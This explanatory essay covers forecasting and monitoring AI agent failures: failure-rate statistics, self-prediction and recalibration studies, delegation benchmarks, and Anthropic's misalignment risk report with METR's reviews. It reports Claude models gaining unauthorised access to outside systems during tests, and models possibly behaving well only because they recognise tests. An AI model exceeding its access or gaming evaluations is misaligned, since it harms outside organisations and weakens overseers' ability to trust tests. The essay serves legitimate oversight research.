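Sampling can't rule out failures that are rare but serious. If an agent fails with probability r, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n runs without a failure, roughly 3/n when n is large. Twenty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, 300 with up to 1%, and 3,000 with up to 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, an agent that does 100,000 tasks would still fail about 100 times.

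The judge's errors make this worse. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a serious failure, and a judge flags 99% of those runs but also 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs it flags 99 real failures and 999 harmless runs, so only 9% of its alarms are real. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't solve the problem. If the developer estimates that the judge flags 1.1% of harmless runs when the true figure is 1%, the corrected failure rate is about zero.

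Finding rare failures is difficult even when the runs are finished and every transcript is available. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside company. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that an AI agent had missed when searching for those with possible internet access.

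Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe. That is good evidence that such incidents were rare in those transcripts, provided that neither the scan nor Claude's review missed many.

But most of the 481 million transcripts probably came from runs without internet access, so the four cases among them don't give the failure rate of a model that has it. In AISI's test, where the model had access, the rate was nine in 43, or 21%. Twenty runs under AISI's conditions would almost certainly have revealed the problem, but they would also have caused some of the harm the test was meant to help prevent. A test without internet access would have been safe, but it might not have shown the behaviour.

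### Training an agent to predict its outcomes

Another approach is to improve the forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent, built on the model Qwen2.5-7B, to state after every action how likely its current attempt was to succeed. In the main experiment, the agent did household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. It made six attempts at each task. When an attempt ended, the training scored every probability that the agent had stated along the way by

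reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

This reward is one minus the Brier score, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. The agent also earned a reward for completing the task. Hathidara tested four variants of this training. The table compares them with the untrained agent, whose pass rate was 20%.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained variants |
|---|---|---|
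| Average calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.23 | 0.14–0.16 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| AUROC between attempts at one task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

Most of the improvement in the first two rows came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts are longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, but the untrained agent's average stated probability of success was 48%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. Over the first three steps, a constant forecast would score 0.16, again about the same as the worst trained agent.

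The agent's higher AUROC over the first three steps shows that it learned something beyond the base rate. A control agent, rewarded only for stating its probability in the right format, reached just 0.71. But the improvement was in telling tasks apart, and none of the variants became detectably better than the untrained agent at predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed.

Even the knowledge about tasks was mostly what the agent already expressed after a few steps, and training made it available sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the simulated home, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But when Hathidara kept only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the agent passed 35% to 36% of them after training and 36% before.

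The training could help an overseer decide which hopeless tasks to hand to a person early on, since that depends on predicting which tasks the agent will fail. But deciding when to stop a bad attempt and start the same task again depends on predicting which attempts will fail, and the trained agent was no better at that in ALFWorld.

A second experiment, with text adventure games, was more encouraging. The AUROC between attempts at the same game rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but it did not rise when measured over whole attempts. Hathidara trained each variant only once and used small models. Larger agents might learn more.

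Pooling all the steps may also make agents look better at forecasting than they are. In experiments on recorded attempts, training raised the pooled AUROC to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in the text games and 0.85 in a simulated shop. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. It did well because late steps mostly belong to failing attempts, and an overseer can count steps without the agent's forecast.

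### Recalibrating on past outcomes

An overseer can learn the base rate without retraining the agent. If an agent has succeeded in 35 of the 100 cases where a forecaster said 80%, the overseer can treat the forecaster's next 80% as 35%. Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues tested on coding agents, makes this correction with a smooth curve.

Whether recalibration is good enough depends on the decision. A team deciding if reviews are worth $30 each needs probabilities that are right overall, which recalibration provides. A team that can review only 10 of 100 patches needs to know which ten are most likely to be faulty, and recalibration normally doesn't change the ranking of one agent's patches. The recalibration curve also depends on past outcomes, so it can become wrong when the agent or its tasks change.

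### Giving a model its own report card

Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, gave models a short record of their past results. They wanted a small model on a phone or laptop to answer the questions it could handle and pass the rest to a larger one. Eleven models with 0.9 to 120 billion parameters answered questions from five datasets covering medicine, factual knowledge, competition maths, scientific programming and university exams. Another model graded each answer "great", "ok" or "bad", using the reference answer where the dataset had one. Before answering, each model predicted the grade it would get.

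Without a record of their past grades, the smaller models typically predicted no better than random guessing. The researchers then added a report card to the prompt, listing the grade the model had received most often on each dataset. This improved prediction accuracy by a mean of up to 55%. Training small models to predict their grades improved accuracy by up to 52% without the extra text in the prompt.

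A report card can raise accuracy a lot without helping a model tell one question from another. Suppose 80% of a model's answers to competition maths problems are graded "bad". If the model recognises these problems and repeats the grade on its card each time, it will be right 80% of the time without identifying the other 20%. That is useful for sending all competition maths to a larger model, but the prediction is only a base rate for a broad class of problems.

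The report cards often didn't help on scientific programming. Ashley and colleagues suspect the grading model wasn't good enough to evaluate the code. If so, the result shows a weakness of the method, since a model that learns to predict a judge's grades will also learn to reproduce the judge's mistakes.

### Giving a model its peers' pass rates

An agent that hands parts of its work to other models has to predict which of them will do it well. *DecisionBench*, by Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests whether records of past performance help with this choice. Eleven models took turns as the orchestrator, the model in charge of a task, which could pass parts of it to any of the other ten. The tasks involved research questions, customer service and calling software functions. The researchers used a fifth of the tasks to measure every model's pass rate on seven skills, such as numerical computation,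 and ran the experiment on the rest.

The table shows how often an orchestrator chose the model with the highest measured pass rate on the relevant skill. A random choice would be right about 10% of the time.

| Information about the other models | Best model chosen |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Summary of companies' claims and public leaderboards | 7.5% |
| Descriptions written by two language models | 15.5% |
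| Measured pass rates, in the prompt and available to look up | 20.8% |
| Measured pass rates, available to look up only | 29.5% |

Measured pass rates helped most, and helped more when the orchestrator had to look them up. Yet average task performance hardly changed, and none of the four kinds of information had a statistically detectable effect on it. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect choices could have raised scores by 15 to 31 percentage points.

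One reason is that the orchestrators rarely delegated work, and did so even less often when they could look up pass rates. The 14.2% in the table comes from 339 choices and the 29.5% from 122, so the number of times an orchestrator chose the best model fell from about 48 to 36. The share rose because the orchestrators made far fewer poor choices.

The records were also short. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's card gave a pass rate of 82% for following company policies, based on 9 successes in 11 tasks. The true rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 95%, so the "best" model for a skill may often have been the luckiest. This would also make the estimated gain from perfect choices too high. Partial pooling would help by moving each pass rate towards the model's overall average.

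The average combines very different results from different orchestrators. On the research questions, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 41% to 57% when it could look up pass rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with every kind of information. Each combination ran only once, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, the experiment shows that a model given an accurate record won't necessarily make better decisions. An overseer could also have language models rate the tasks, then use a formula to choose the agent from those ratings and the record.

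### Deciding whether a model is safe to use

The hardest forecasts in oversight concern whether a model will cause serious harm. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument combines several kinds of evidence:

- tests of what the models could do without being noticed
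- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- evidence about how the training could have produced misalignment
- tests of the models' behaviour
- monitoring and other safeguards that could limit the harm

Much of this is familiar from forecasts about ordinary tasks, with earlier models as the reference class and the behavioural tests as graded samples. But here the outcome has never happened, so there is no base rate, and a clean record can't rule out a small risk.

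METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low. They gave more weight to the limits of the models' abilities than to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

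The review assessed Anthropic's evidence and made no independent measurements. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, and those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

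METR has had more evidence to use in other reviews. When it assessed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, METR (2026) also used outside research, its own measurements of the model's time horizon and early results from unreleased tests. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the behavioural evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

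The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on how independent its four lines of evidence are. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", while each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them can justify the stronger conclusion. If two independent findings each make misalignment four times less likely relative to the alternative, together they make it 16 times less likely. But if both earlier and new models behaved well in tests only because they recognised the tests, then the earlier models' record and the new models' results share the same flaw, and together they may be little stronger as evidence than either alone.

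It is also hard to tell afterwards who forecast well. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe in some period at 1% and another at 0.01%. If nothing happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from AI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science behind such forecasts is still immature. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests.

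Forecasters could build a track record on smaller questions, such as how many unauthorised actions a careful review will find in the next 100,000 internal runs. Reviewers could check those forecasts within weeks and see whether a company's expectations are usually too optimistic. A good record would still be only indirect evidence about a catastrophe, because common minor failures may have different causes from a rare severe one.
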